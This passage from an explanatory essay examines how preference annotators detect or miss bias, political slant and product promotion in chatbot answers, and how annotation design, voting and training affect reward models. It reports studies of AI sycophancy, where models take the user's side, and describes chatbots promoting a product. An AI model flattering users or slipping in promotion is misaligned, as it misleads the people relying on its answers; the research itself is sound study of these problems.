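Hube and colleagues also tried to reduce this bias by asking some workers to think about how other workers would respond, and by making some aware that their own opinions might bias their labels. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) reports that both methods reduced the bias. For preference data, asking annotators to imagine others' responses could strengthen a slant that most of them share, because it draws each annotator towards what she thinks is the common view. Reminding annotators about their own opinions doesn't carry that risk, but an annotator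 who is anxious to be fair might overcorrect and flag reasonable statements from her own side.

Gemalmaz and Yin expressed the effect of agreement as a formula. It places annotators and statements on a scale from 0, extremely liberal, to 1, extremely conservative. The probability that an annotator gives a statement the more favourable label, such as "neutral" or "factual", is

P = e^(−a[(1 − p)(s − c)² + pz])

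Here c is the annotator's position and s is the statement's. The value of z is 0 if the statement deserves the favourable label and 1 if it doesn't. The number p ranges from 0, for someone who judges purely by agreement, to 1, for someone unaffected by it. Increasing a makes every annotator stricter.

If a is 2 and p is 0.5, for example, an annotator who shares a statement's politics will flag 63% of opinionated statements and no fair ones. An annotator at the opposite end of the scale will flag 86% of the opinionated statements, but also 63% of the fair ones. So a developer can't solve the problem by sending left-leaning answers to conservatives and right-leaning answers to liberals. Those annotators would catch more of the slant but also flag much that was fair.

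Gemalmaz and Yin's own experiment found a much weaker effect. They asked 110 workers in the United States to sort 12 statements about gun control into factual statements and opinions, regardless of whether the workers agreed with the statements or thought them accurate. Liberal workers' mistakes favoured liberal statements slightly more than conservative workers' mistakes did. But across all 12 statements, the correlation between workers' politics and the direction of their mistakes was only 0.09, which could easily be chance. The correlation rose to about 0.25 on some subsets of the statements.

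Their answer key also shows how hard it is to set a standard. "Gun bans alleviate intimate partner homicide" counted as factual, while "Easy usage of the guns increases firearm related deaths" counted as an opinion. Both are causal claims that a researcher could test. A worker who gave both the same label would be marked wrong on one of them, but it would be hard to explain why.

Beliefs also affect what people find offensive, which differs from judging bias but raises the same difficulty. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues asked politically diverse participants to rate the toxicity of posts, some containing anti-Black language and some written in African American English. Conservatives and people with high scores on a scale of racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity than other participants did in the anti-Black posts, and more in the posts written in African American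 English.

These participants were therefore not simply more lenient or more strict. Telling them to flag more posts might have caught more of the anti-Black language but also produced more complaints about the dialect. Sap and colleagues also found that a popular automatic toxicity detector's ratings reflected only particular beliefs and perspectives. A reward model could inherit its annotators' outlook in the same way, and its scores would not reveal whose outlook it was.

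### Slant that both parties see

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) found that Democrats and Republicans mostly agree on which way chatbots lean, which suggests that people's politics don't fully decide what they call biased. The researchers put questions on 30 political topics to 24 language models from eight companies. They then showed the answers, without naming the models, to 10,007 people in the United States, who compared the models in pairs and judged their partisan slant. The participants made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each.

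Democrats and Republicans both saw nearly all the models as significantly biased towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, though companies have since replaced the models in the study. Stanford's business school reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

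The Democrats' judgements are more informative, because Democrats had no partisan reason to complain. So people can recognise a slant towards their own side, at least when their task is to compare two answers for slant.

However, participants who called an answer left-leaning weren't necessarily calling it unfair. A Democrat may recognise her party's position in an answer and think the evidence supports it, so agreement about which way an answer leans doesn't show that the lean is unwarranted.

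The researchers also tested instructing the models to be neutral. The models then expressed more ambivalence, and participants perceived less left-leaning bias. This drop in perceived bias was largest among Republicans, and Polarization Research Lab reports that users' satisfaction also rose. Perceived slant therefore depends on the text as well as the reader.

How slanted a model seems also depends on the rules of the test. A Washington Post test limited answers to 30 words and treated the presence of arguments from both sides as a sign of balance. In the LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a user re-ran the test under the same rules and got similar results. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62.0% without the word limit, and to 34.0% without any of the newspaper's standing instructions to the model.

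A 30-word answer has little room for two sides, so the test partly measured the effect of brevity. Preference annotators could also mistake brevity for bias. If their instructions treat one-sidedness as bias, they may flag short answers more often than long ones, and the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher.

### Answers that take the reader's side

An annotator's views can also affect her choice without her considering whether an answer is biased. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) examines sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. It analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views.

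In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues examined how this affects the people who receive such answers. Participants received advice about conflicts with other people, either from a model that tended to take their side or from one that didn't. The table shows how many points sycophancy raised or lowered their average ratings in one analysis.

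| Rating | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.38 |
| Trust in the model's performance | +0.29 |
| Moral trust in the model | +0.31 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.51 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.08 |
| Likelihood of trying to repair the relationship | −0.53 |

All six effects were statistically significant. The participants rated one-sided advice higher in quality and trusted its source more, although an outsider might have marked it down for ignoring the other person's side. Sharing an answer's slant may therefore make someone less likely to notice it and make the answer seem better than it is, which would lower d and raise g in the earlier formula.

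Cheng and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy affected some people more than others. It moved people with more favourable attitudes to AI further towards believing they were in the right. No other difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so the analysis offers little help to a developer who wants to recruit annotators unaffected by sycophancy.

These participants were reading advice about their own behaviour, whereas many preference annotators judge answers to strangers' questions. An annotator who reads that a stranger was right to shout at his brother has no reason to feel flattered. Annotators using Anthropic's early interface were closer to the participants' position, because they held the conversations themselves. On political questions such as rent caps, however, an answer to a stranger can still match the annotator's own view.

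### When an accurate answer looks slanted

Annotators can also penalise accurate answers for perceived slant. Suppose a user asks why the climate is warming, and the better of two answers says plainly that human emissions are the main cause. An annotator who associates that statement with one party may call it slanted and choose the vaguer answer. The formula for missed bias also applies here. If the accurate answer has a quality advantage of 1, and 38% of annotators penalise it by 3 for perceived slant, it will win only half of its comparisons.

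Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this worry in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models on popular datasets of true and false statements and then measured the models' political bias. Training for truthfulness tended to make the models lean left. Existing open-source reward models trained on ordinary human preference data also leaned left, and the bias was stronger in larger models. If accuracy and left-leaning bias are linked in a reward model, training away the bias may also reduce accuracy.

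The finding doesn't show that left-leaning claims are more often true. The reward models may have learned to favour topics or phrases that happened to accompany true statements in those datasets, much as the hotel model in Moya and colleagues' experiment came to rely on irrelevant details. Fulay and colleagues say their results raise questions about the datasets that researchers use to represent truthfulness.

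A researcher could separate these explanations by testing a reward model on true statements that are unwelcome to different political sides. Conservatives may be more likely to resist the statement about emissions, while some on the left may resist the statement that nuclear power causes few deaths per unit of electricity. A reward model that had learned accuracy would score both statements above their false counterparts, while one that had learned a political style would do so more reliably for the emissions statement.

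We also can't tell how much human annotators contributed to the bias in existing reward models. Larger models may carry over more political bias from their earlier training on ordinary text, or they may learn more of any slant in the preference data.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't believe that their participants were mistaking facts for slant. They argue that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and that members of both parties saw slant on many of them. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to every question an annotator sees. An ambivalent answer is appropriate when a user asks whether a city should cap rents, but it would mislead a user who asks what causes global warming. Annotators who reward answers for sounding neutral could teach the reward model to prefer ambivalence in both cases.

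Researchers and governments haven't settled what neutrality would mean for a chatbot. *A Large-Scale Human Evaluation of AI Responses* (2026) cites a position paper by Fisher and colleagues. According to its title, political neutrality in AI is impossible but can be approximated. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall wrote that the Trump administration wanted AI to be "free from ideological bias" but had not yet explained how to define or measure such bias. He wrote that this effectively left developers to choose their models' ideological direction.

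### How far a mixed panel and a written standard help

One reply to these difficulties is to recruit annotators with different politics and give them all the same written standard. The likely benefit of a mixed panel depends on how often each side notices slant. Suppose annotators notice slant in 10% of cases when they agree with it and 30% when they don't, the rates at which participants in the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues disagreed that their assistant was balanced. Suppose also that they apply a penalty of 3 when they notice, and that every pair sets a slanted answer against an equally good neutral one. The reward model would then learn these penalties:

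| Panel | Penalty for left-leaning slant | Penalty for right-leaning slant |
|---|---|---|
| 80% left-leaning, 20% right-leaning | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Half and half | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With the lopsided panel, the reward model would score a left-slanted answer above an equally good right-slanted one, even though annotators objected equally strongly to either slant when they noticed it. The mixed panel would remove that difference, but annotators wouldn't notice more slant overall, so the learned penalty would stay small.

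Balancing annotators politically doesn't remove the preference for agreement either. If annotators write their own prompts, those on the left may reward left-leaning answers and those on the right may reward right-leaning ones. These political preferences could cancel out across the data, but in both groups the winning answer would agree with the person who wrote the prompt. The reward model could then learn to infer each user's views and favour answers that agree with them.

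Having annotators with opposing views discuss their labels may not reduce bias. Gemalmaz and Yin cite a 2020 experiment by Duan and colleagues in which workers with different beliefs interacted on the same task, and their labels became no less biased.

The right mix of annotators is also not obvious. Hube and colleagues describe a study by Yano, Resnik and Smith in which crowd workers labelled the political bias of statements. Moderates perceived less bias than others, while conservatives perceived more, both liberal and conservative. Most of the workers were moderates. A developer who recruited from such a pool without considering politics would probably get fewer flags than one who recruited equal numbers from each political group, and could not tell from the number of flags which panel was right. Balancing parties also does not correct a slant that both parties share, such as one in favour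 of their own country.

A written standard gives annotators something other than their own opinions to judge by. *Detecting Biased Statements in Wikipedia* (Hube and Fetahu, 2018) describes a well-known example, Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which requires articles to represent all possible views on a controversial matter proportionally and to avoid opinionated language. Annotators can apply the rule on language fairly easily whatever their politics, but the rule on proportion is harder because they first have to agree on how much support each view has.

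The wording of a standard can affect how much annotators disagree. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* cites research by Jakobsen and colleagues (2022) in which people labelled arguments under different guidelines, and the differences between social groups' labels varied widely with the guidelines. So a developer could try several versions of a standard on a politically mixed group and keep one that reduces the differences. The developer would still have to check that annotators were agreeing on the right answers, since a rule to flag any mention of a political party would also produce close agreement.

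People don't set their opinions aside just because a guideline tells them to. Hube and colleagues' task already explained what counted as biased wording and gave several examples of each label, but their later results suggest that such explanations leave considerable room for opinion, especially among people who feel strongly.

A written standard may work better for promotion than for politics. Few people have strong convictions about budgeting apps, and a developer could require any answer that recommends a single product to compare it with others or give a reason tied to the user's needs. That rule would allow the recommendation for the couple with two currencies but not the Coinleaf answer. But an annotator who uses and likes Coinleaf might be slower to notice the problem, just as workers in the 2019 study found opinions neutral when they shared them.

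## Which changes to the annotation task raise detection?

A written standard helps only if annotators receive one, and the instructions developers have published contain almost nothing about bias. Under those instructions, an annotator could notice that the thorough budgeting answer favours Coinleaf and still be right to choose it. Developers could change the instructions, the questions annotators answer, the pairs they see, and how their answers are combined.

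### Bias in the published instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following users' instructions. For its final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. The instructions mention bias once, under harmlessness, as "biased language against a particular group". That covers an insult to immigrants but not a plug for Coinleaf or a lopsided answer about rent caps. A labeller could mark the plug down under truthfulness for being misleading, but the examples given there were all invented, false or doubtful claims.

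In these evaluations, labellers usually put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. But they had to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or medical advice. The Coinleaf answer would probably meet these conditions. When the labellers produced the training data, they put helpfulness first, so a mild objection to promotion counted for even less in the choices used to train the reward model.

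The chip company Nvidia has published three preference datasets with their guidelines. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added a direct choice between two answers, in which instruction following mattered most, then correctness, formatting and clarity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 40,000 such choices under longer guidelines, with twelve checkboxes for specific faults such as contradictions and outdated information. None of the checkboxes is for bias, and the closest is "Key information is missing", which an annotator could tick because the Coinleaf answer mentions no other app.

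| Instructions | Is bias named? | Is it defined? | How does it rank against helpfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, final evaluations | Only as biased language against a group | No | Above it, except where the other answer is much more helpful and only slightly more harmful |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | No | No | It has no rank |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Only as a reason to skip a task | No | It has no rank |

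The HelpSteer3 annotators also had to skip some of the questions where promotion matters most. They didn't judge answers to questions about the assistant itself, where a model has the best opportunity to praise itself or its maker, or to requests for financial advice, which might include the question about budgeting apps. Before annotation began, the researchers removed answers with "bias and stereotypes" and other unsafe material. These exclusions sensibly protect annotators and avoid legal trouble, but they leave few human judgements of biased answers on these subjects for training a reward model.

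These guidelines belong to a 2022 model and a series of public datasets, and the instructions that large developers use today may differ.

### What the evidence for each change comes from

None of the experiments behind the changes discussed here had people judge high-quality answers with planted promotion or slant, so the effect of these changes on such answers is inferred from other tasks.

| Change | Nearest evidence |
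|---|---|
| Asking separately about bias | People marking errors in answers, or labelling the side a sentence takes |
| Rating each attribute | Crowd ratings of accuracy; reward models trained on several ratings |
| Marking the biased passage | Propaganda in news articles |
| Making matched pairs by editing | Reward models trained on pairs that differ only in formatting |
| Detailed guidelines with examples | Hate speech in Twitter posts |
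| Rating answers one at a time | Ordinary chatbot answers |
| Asking for written reasons | Ordinary chatbot answers, with some choices secretly swapped |

### Asking about bias separately

Before annotators choose the better answer overall, a developer could ask them whether each answer favours a product, group or side more than the question and evidence warrant. This gives them a reason to look for bias and somewhere to record it. In the writing experiment, raters with a similar task judged that 86% of the assistant's full sentences supported the intended side.

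OpenAI's labellers did something similar for toxicity in a separate test reported by Ouyang and colleagues. They rated how toxic each output was, then whether it was more toxic than they would expect given the input, and only then ranked the outputs. The comparison with the input would suit bias well, because asking only whether an answer favours one product would also catch justified recommendations.

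The order of the questions probably matters. Hosking and colleagues' raters gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely if they had marked the errors first. Asking about bias before the choice may therefore increase the penalty as well as detection. Asking afterwards can't influence the choice, but an annotator who has just preferred the Coinleaf answer may be reluctant to report a serious fault in it. To measure how much the bias question changes people's choices, a developer could randomly assign half the annotators to each order.

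The extra question takes time and will produce false alarms. In the book experiment, about one shopper in nine reported bias on a plain search page, and an annotator who answers the same question all day may come to suspect every brand name. The developer needs to measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate before and after adding the question.

Annotators could rate bias from 1 to 5 as one of several attributes, instead of answering a yes-or-no question about it. An annotator could then choose the thorough answer and still give it a 2 for fairness, so the ratings would record her objection. Adding attributes doesn't seem to make reward models much less accurate. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another to predict only helpfulness. The two scored 92.4 and 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often reward models prefer the better of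 two answers. But bias was not among the five attributes, and RewardBench doesn't test for promotion or political slant.

Adding a separate rating doesn't give annotators knowledge they lack. When Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated accuracy alone, they still scored short answers with major errors almost as high as correct ones. The halo effect may also spread from one rating to the next, so an annotator who admires the budgeting advice might give it a 5 for fairness too.

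A fairness rating is also useful only if it affects annotators' choices or is itself used to train the reward model. In the HelpSteer2 data, the strength of annotators' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in their helpfulness ratings. If annotators don't think of fairness as part of helpfulness, a fairness rating might have little effect on their choices, and a reward model trained only on those choices would learn little from it.

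Annotators could also mark the passage they consider biased. A reviewer can then check the complaint quickly, and an annotator who cannot find a passage to mark may realise she was reacting to something else. Marking passages thoroughly is slow, as the newspaper propaganda project showed, but a developer could avoid most of the delay by asking for a passage only when an annotator has flagged the answer.

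Omissions need a different method because no passage contains them. Annotators should be able to write down what is missing, for example that an answer about rent caps never mentions new construction. This would be more informative than the HelpSteer3 checkbox for missing information, where a tick could mean anything from a forgotten date to a one-sided argument.

### Editing one answer to make the pair

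The answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways besides promotion. An editor could instead create a pair from the thorough Coinleaf answer by rewriting only the sentences that favour the app and keeping the advice about categories and limits. The two versions would be almost equal in quality, so even a small penalty for promotion would affect the choice, and annotators might notice the promotion more often because little else differs. The experiment with bold text suggested that a few hundred such pairs might be enough to shift a reward model's preferences.

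Removing the promotion without changing the quality is difficult. If the editor deletes every mention of Coinleaf, the user no longer learns of any app to try, so an annotator could reasonably prefer the promotional version. If the editor adds three other apps and compares them, the neutral version becomes longer and probably more useful. A separate group could rate the two versions for usefulness, with each person seeing only one so that the contrast doesn't draw attention to the brand.

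Ordinary rules for breaking ties can also distort the result. Under both HelpSteer guidelines, annotators who consider two answers equally good should slightly prefer the shorter one. Suppose the neutral version is longer because it compares several apps, and one annotator in five notices the promotion and applies a penalty of 3. If the rest all follow the rule, the Coinleaf version will win 81% of the time. Without the rule it would win 41%, as calculated earlier for quality-matched pairs.

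The editor already knows which version is biased, so the developer doesn't need annotators to label the edited pairs. The developer can use some pairs as seeded tests of its annotators and train the reward model on others, with the neutral version marked as chosen. The editor should add promotion to some neutral answers as well as remove it from promotional ones. Otherwise the edited version would always be the neutral one, and the reward model might learn to recognise the editor's style instead of the promotion.

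### Longer guidelines with examples

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two purposes of annotation. Descriptive annotation records annotators' different beliefs, while prescriptive annotation requires them all to apply one standard, whatever they believe. The researchers argue that a developer who hasn't decided between the two ends up with data that serves neither purpose.

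They tested the difference by having 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group went by their personal feelings, another applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech. On the agreement scale used here, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
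|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition was no better than asking people how they felt. If the same is true of bias, a developer who just adds "avoid biased answers" to the criteria shouldn't expect detection to improve much. The annotators in Hahm and colleagues' survey had a roughly similar instruction.

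The annotators don't seem to have reached close agreement by giving nearly every item the same label. If the percentages are averages over pairs of annotators, the rarer label made up about 17% of labels in the group with detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other two. The guidelines therefore seem to have changed which posts people labelled as hateful much more than how many they labelled that way.

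Annotators can agree and still be wrong, and hate speech is easier than bias to judge from the text alone. Annotators can learn from guidelines what counts as an unfair recommendation, but not which other budgeting apps exist. Guidelines will probably help most when annotators see the relevant feature but disagree about whether it is a fault, and least when the answer omits something they don't know about.

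Röttger and colleagues also describe the drawbacks. Whoever writes the guidelines must know the subject and the material and decide whose view to adopt, and annotators need training and time to look things up. Even extensive guidelines leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement. But outsiders can read a published standard and object to it, which they can't do with one that exists only in annotators' heads.

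The choice of examples will affect the false alarm rate. If every example shows a brand name in a biased answer, annotators may learn to flag brand names. A pair of similar answers, one biased and one not, would teach the distinction better. The Coinleaf answer and the justified recommendation to the couple with two currencies are one such pair. For political slant, the examples should include answers that lean each way, and one-sided answers that are fair because the evidence is one-sided.

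### Rating answers one at a time

Developers usually ask annotators to choose between answers because they believe people compare answers more reliably than they rate them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one task, annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer, or neither, and said how much better it was. Two people annotated each item, and the same two did both tasks on it at different times.

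Agreement was about the same, at 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for choices. But people often disagreed about different items in the two tasks. The lists of items with the widest disagreement in each task had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical lists. Individual annotators weren't very consistent across the tasks either. The choice implied by a person's two single ratings matched their direct choice 60% of the time, counting "neither" as a third option.

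So neither format neutrally records a fixed opinion, and a developer can't assume that annotators will miss the same biases in both. The study doesn't show which format is better for detecting bias, because annotators judged only "quality", a term the instructions deliberately left undefined.

Seeing two answers side by side can help annotators notice what one leaves out, while rating each answer on its own lets them mark down a promotional answer even if the other is just as bad. A developer could combine these advantages by showing both answers together and asking about bias in each one separately. Annotators could then record that both answers promote Coinleaf.

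### Why a single flag should lead to a review

Several annotators often judge the same pair, and developers usually look for agreement among them. Relying on agreement makes detection worse for a fault that most people miss. Suppose each annotator independently notices bias in 20% of biased answers and wrongly flags 5% of fair ones. If n annotators read an answer, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, where d is each annotator's chance of flagging it. A majority requires two flags out of three or three out of five.

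| Rule for flagging an answer | Biased answers caught | Fair answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 20% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 10% | 0.7% |
| Majority of five | 6% | 0.1% |
| Any one of three | 49% | 14% |
| Any one of five | 67% | 23% |

Majority voting improves detection only if each annotator notices the bias more than half the time. Below that rate, every extra pair of annotators makes the majority more likely to miss it.

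Some common ways of cleaning preference data have a similar effect. In both HelpSteer preference datasets, three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most. If three of five annotators call the Coinleaf answer "better", while two notice the promotion and call the neutral answer "better", the two objections are discarded and the pair enters the training data as a clear win for Coinleaf. At a detection rate of 20%, objections would be lost this way in 61% of pairs judged by five annotators, assuming that noticing the promotion always reversed an annotator's judgement and that everyone who missed it preferred the Coinleaf answer.

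With only three annotators, a lone objector's judgement can't be dropped in this way, but if the three are too far apart, the researchers exclude the pair. Wang and colleagues exclude such pairs from HelpSteer3 partly because some annotators may have missed important aspects. That is a good reason not to train on the majority's choice, but these pairs are the most worth rereading for bias. In the HelpSteer2 data, this kind of filtering raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement it removed was surely noise, but we can't tell from the rise how much came from annotators noticing something the others had missed.

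The "any one flag" rule catches far more bias, but a developer can't treat a flag as proof that an answer is biased. If 50 of 1,000 answers were biased, five annotators would flag about 34 of the biased answers and 215 of the fair ones, so only 14% of the flagged answers would be biased. Deleting them all would remove more than a fifth of the fair answers, perhaps including most answers that recommend any product.

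Sending the flagged answers to a more careful reviewer avoids both problems. In the example, she would read about 250 answers instead of 1,000. If she recognised 80% of the biased answers she saw and wrongly confirmed 5% of the fair ones, she would confirm 27 biased answers and 11 fair ones. Together, the two stages would catch 54% of the bias, and 71% of the confirmed flags would be correct. The reviewer's rates are invented for illustration, but the gain comes from giving her more time and the annotator's specific complaint, which voters don't get.

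The figures for "any one flag" assume that annotators' misses are independent, which is optimistic. If everyone notices the most blatant fifth of biased answers and nobody notices the rest, each annotator still has a hit rate of 20%, but five together catch no more than one does. Annotators who share a political outlook or don't know the market for budgeting apps will tend to miss the same things. Five people with different knowledge should therefore catch more than five similar people with the same individual hit rates.

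### What written reasons reveal

HelpSteer3 annotators had to explain each choice in 10 to 50 words, and these explanations might show whether they noticed bias. Wang and colleagues searched the explanations for words linked to the attributes they had asked about. About half mentioned correctness, half coherence, and almost a third length or detail. The word lists had no terms for fairness or one-sidedness, so the results don't show how often annotators objected to bias.

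People's explanations may also have little to do with what made them choose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method that psychologists developed to study choices between faces. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. In four of these trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them it was the one they had selected, and asked for a reason. In 91% of these 200 trials, the participant didn't object to the swap.

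One participant had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But clear cases like this were a minority:

| What the written reason described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
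| The swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

So participants clearly defended an answer they had rejected in about one trial in five, rather than nine in ten. When participants hadn't reported the swap and gave a reason specific enough to trace to one of the answers, the reason matched their original choice more often than the swapped answer. Some may also have noticed the swap without reporting it. Including responses to a final questionnaire, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

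The conditions made swaps easy to miss. The page where participants wrote their reasons showed only one answer, whereas annotation tools often keep both on the screen. Many of the original choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. AI models first sorted the reasons, and a person then checked the sorting. None of the answers had a planted bias, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would overlook promotion.

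It does show that a plausible reason for a choice is weak evidence of what caused it. Wu also cites an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. An annotator swayed by a confident tone may likewise write that the Coinleaf answer is more detailed, which is true but may have had little to do with her choice.

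A specific objection is still useful because a reviewer can check it against the text, whether or not it determined the annotator's choice. For example, an annotator might write that an answer recommends only Coinleaf without saying why. But if she doesn't mention promotion, the reviewer can't conclude that she missed it or that the answer contains none. Written reasons can therefore help reviewers find biased answers, but counting how often annotators mention bias would give a poor estimate of how often they detect it.

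Training reward models on the reasons hasn't clearly helped either. Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 explanations to train a model to write a comparison of two answers before naming the better one. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a model that learned only to name the better answer. Reasons about bias might be more useful, but this experiment didn't test them separately.

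### Using the bias score as a weight or as a condition

Once annotators have rated bias, the developer has to decide how the rating affects training. It can subtract a weighted bias score from the quality score:

total = quality − λ × bias

Here λ is the amount of quality an answer needs to make up for one point of bias. Alternatively, the developer can reject every answer whose bias exceeds a set limit and choose the best of the rest.

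Suppose the Coinleaf answer has a quality score of 4 and a bias score of 1, while the thin neutral answer scores 2 and 0. With λ = 1, the Coinleaf answer wins by 3 to 2. With λ = 3, it loses by 1 to 2. But training may then produce a more thorough promotional answer with a quality score of 6, which wins by 3 to 2. With any fixed λ, enough quality, or enough of what the reward model wrongly scores as quality, can always outweigh the bias. A condition that rejects any answer with a bias score of 1 would exclude both promotional answers, however good their advice was.

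A condition is only as good as the detection behind it. Take the earlier example of best-of-16 sampling, in which 20% of the chatbot's answers promote Coinleaf and all of these rank above the neutral ones. Without a check, users see promotion 97% of the time. If a check rejects promotional answers at the rates below, and its mistakes are independent, the developer still often selects one that got through:

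| Promotional answers that the check rejects | Users who see promotion |
|---|---|
| 20% | 94% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 95% | 15% |

A moderately good check achieves little here because one missed answer among 16 is enough to win. The developer would do better to train the chatbot to write fewer promotional answers, so that fewer reach the check.

False alarms also do more harm under a condition, which removes a wrongly flagged answer altogether, than under a weight, which takes off some points but may still let the answer win. If one unreviewed flag from any of five annotators were enough to fail the condition, 23% of fair answers would be rejected at the false alarm rate assumed above.

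Existing practice includes parts of both methods. The InstructGPT rule let a large advantage in helpfulness outweigh a slight harm but not a serious one. HelpSteer annotators could mark both answers as invalid, and in HelpSteer3 a single such vote removed the pair. That option was only for answers so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. If annotators could also use it for bias, they could reject both answers when both promote Coinleaf. The developer should keep the rejected answers to train the bias check, because deleting them would leave the objection out of the reward model's training data.

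A pass/fail condition seems better suited to product promotion than to political slant, because a reviewer can check fairly easily whether an answer justifies recommending a single product. Annotators disagree much more about what counts as slant, and some would use a veto to reject accurate answers. Giving slant a modest weight instead would limit the damage from those mistakes, although a well-written slanted answer could still win.

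## Does training raters help?

Annotators may fail to recognise bias even when they are asked a good question about it, and training is the obvious remedy. An annotator will probably flag more answers after an hour's lesson on hidden promotion, but that could happen only because the lesson made her suspicious of every answer that names a product.

### Better discrimination or greater suspicion?

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. In this model, each answer gives an annotator an impression of how biased it is, and she flags the answer if that impression passes a threshold. Biased answers seem more biased on average, but some fair answers seem more biased than some biased ones. Training can lower her threshold, so that she flags more answers of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart, or it can improve her discrimination by widening the gap between her impressions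 of biased and fair answers.

The sensitivity measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") expresses that gap in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. An annotator who cannot tell biased answers from fair ones has a d′ of 0.

Suppose an annotator flags 20% of biased answers and 5% of fair ones, which gives a d′ of 0.80. After training she flags 50% and 25%. Her hit rate has more than doubled, but her d′ has fallen to 0.67, so she has become slightly worse at telling biased answers from fair ones. If her false alarm rate had stayed at 5%, her d′ would have risen to 1.64.

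The table also shows what a reward model would learn from her choices in pairs of answers matched for quality, if she applied a penalty of 3 to every answer she flagged. The last column compares a fair answer that recommends one app for a good reason with an equally good answer that names no app.

| Annotator | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Learned penalty for promotion | Learned penalty for a justified recommendation |
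|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| More suspicious | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Better at discriminating | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Greater suspicion can still be useful. If 50 of 1,000 answers are biased, the more suspicious annotator catches 25 of them instead of 10, though she also flags 238 fair answers instead of 48. A developer with enough reviewers might accept the extra false flags. But it could probably get much the same result without paying for a course, by telling annotators to flag an answer whenever they are in doubt.

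Many studies of training compare people's average ratings of good and bad items and treat a wider gap as a sign of better judgement. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke argue in *Mean Rating Difference Scores Are Poor Measures of Discernment* (2024) that this measure can make training look effective when it isn't. The example above has the same problem, since the gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate grew from 15 points to 25 while d′ fell.

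The measure d′ also has a weakness, because it assumes that impressions of biased and fair answers follow normal curves with the same spread. If annotators rate their suspicion on a scale, a researcher can avoid this assumption by plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every cut-off and measuring the area under the curve. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen biased answer gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen fair one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

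### Warnings

The simplest training is a warning. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested warnings in a follow-up to the earlier experiment with opinionated writing assistants. For this test, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. An assistant based on GPT-4 offered some of them suggestions that favoured one side. The researchers had measured everyone's opinions weeks earlier.

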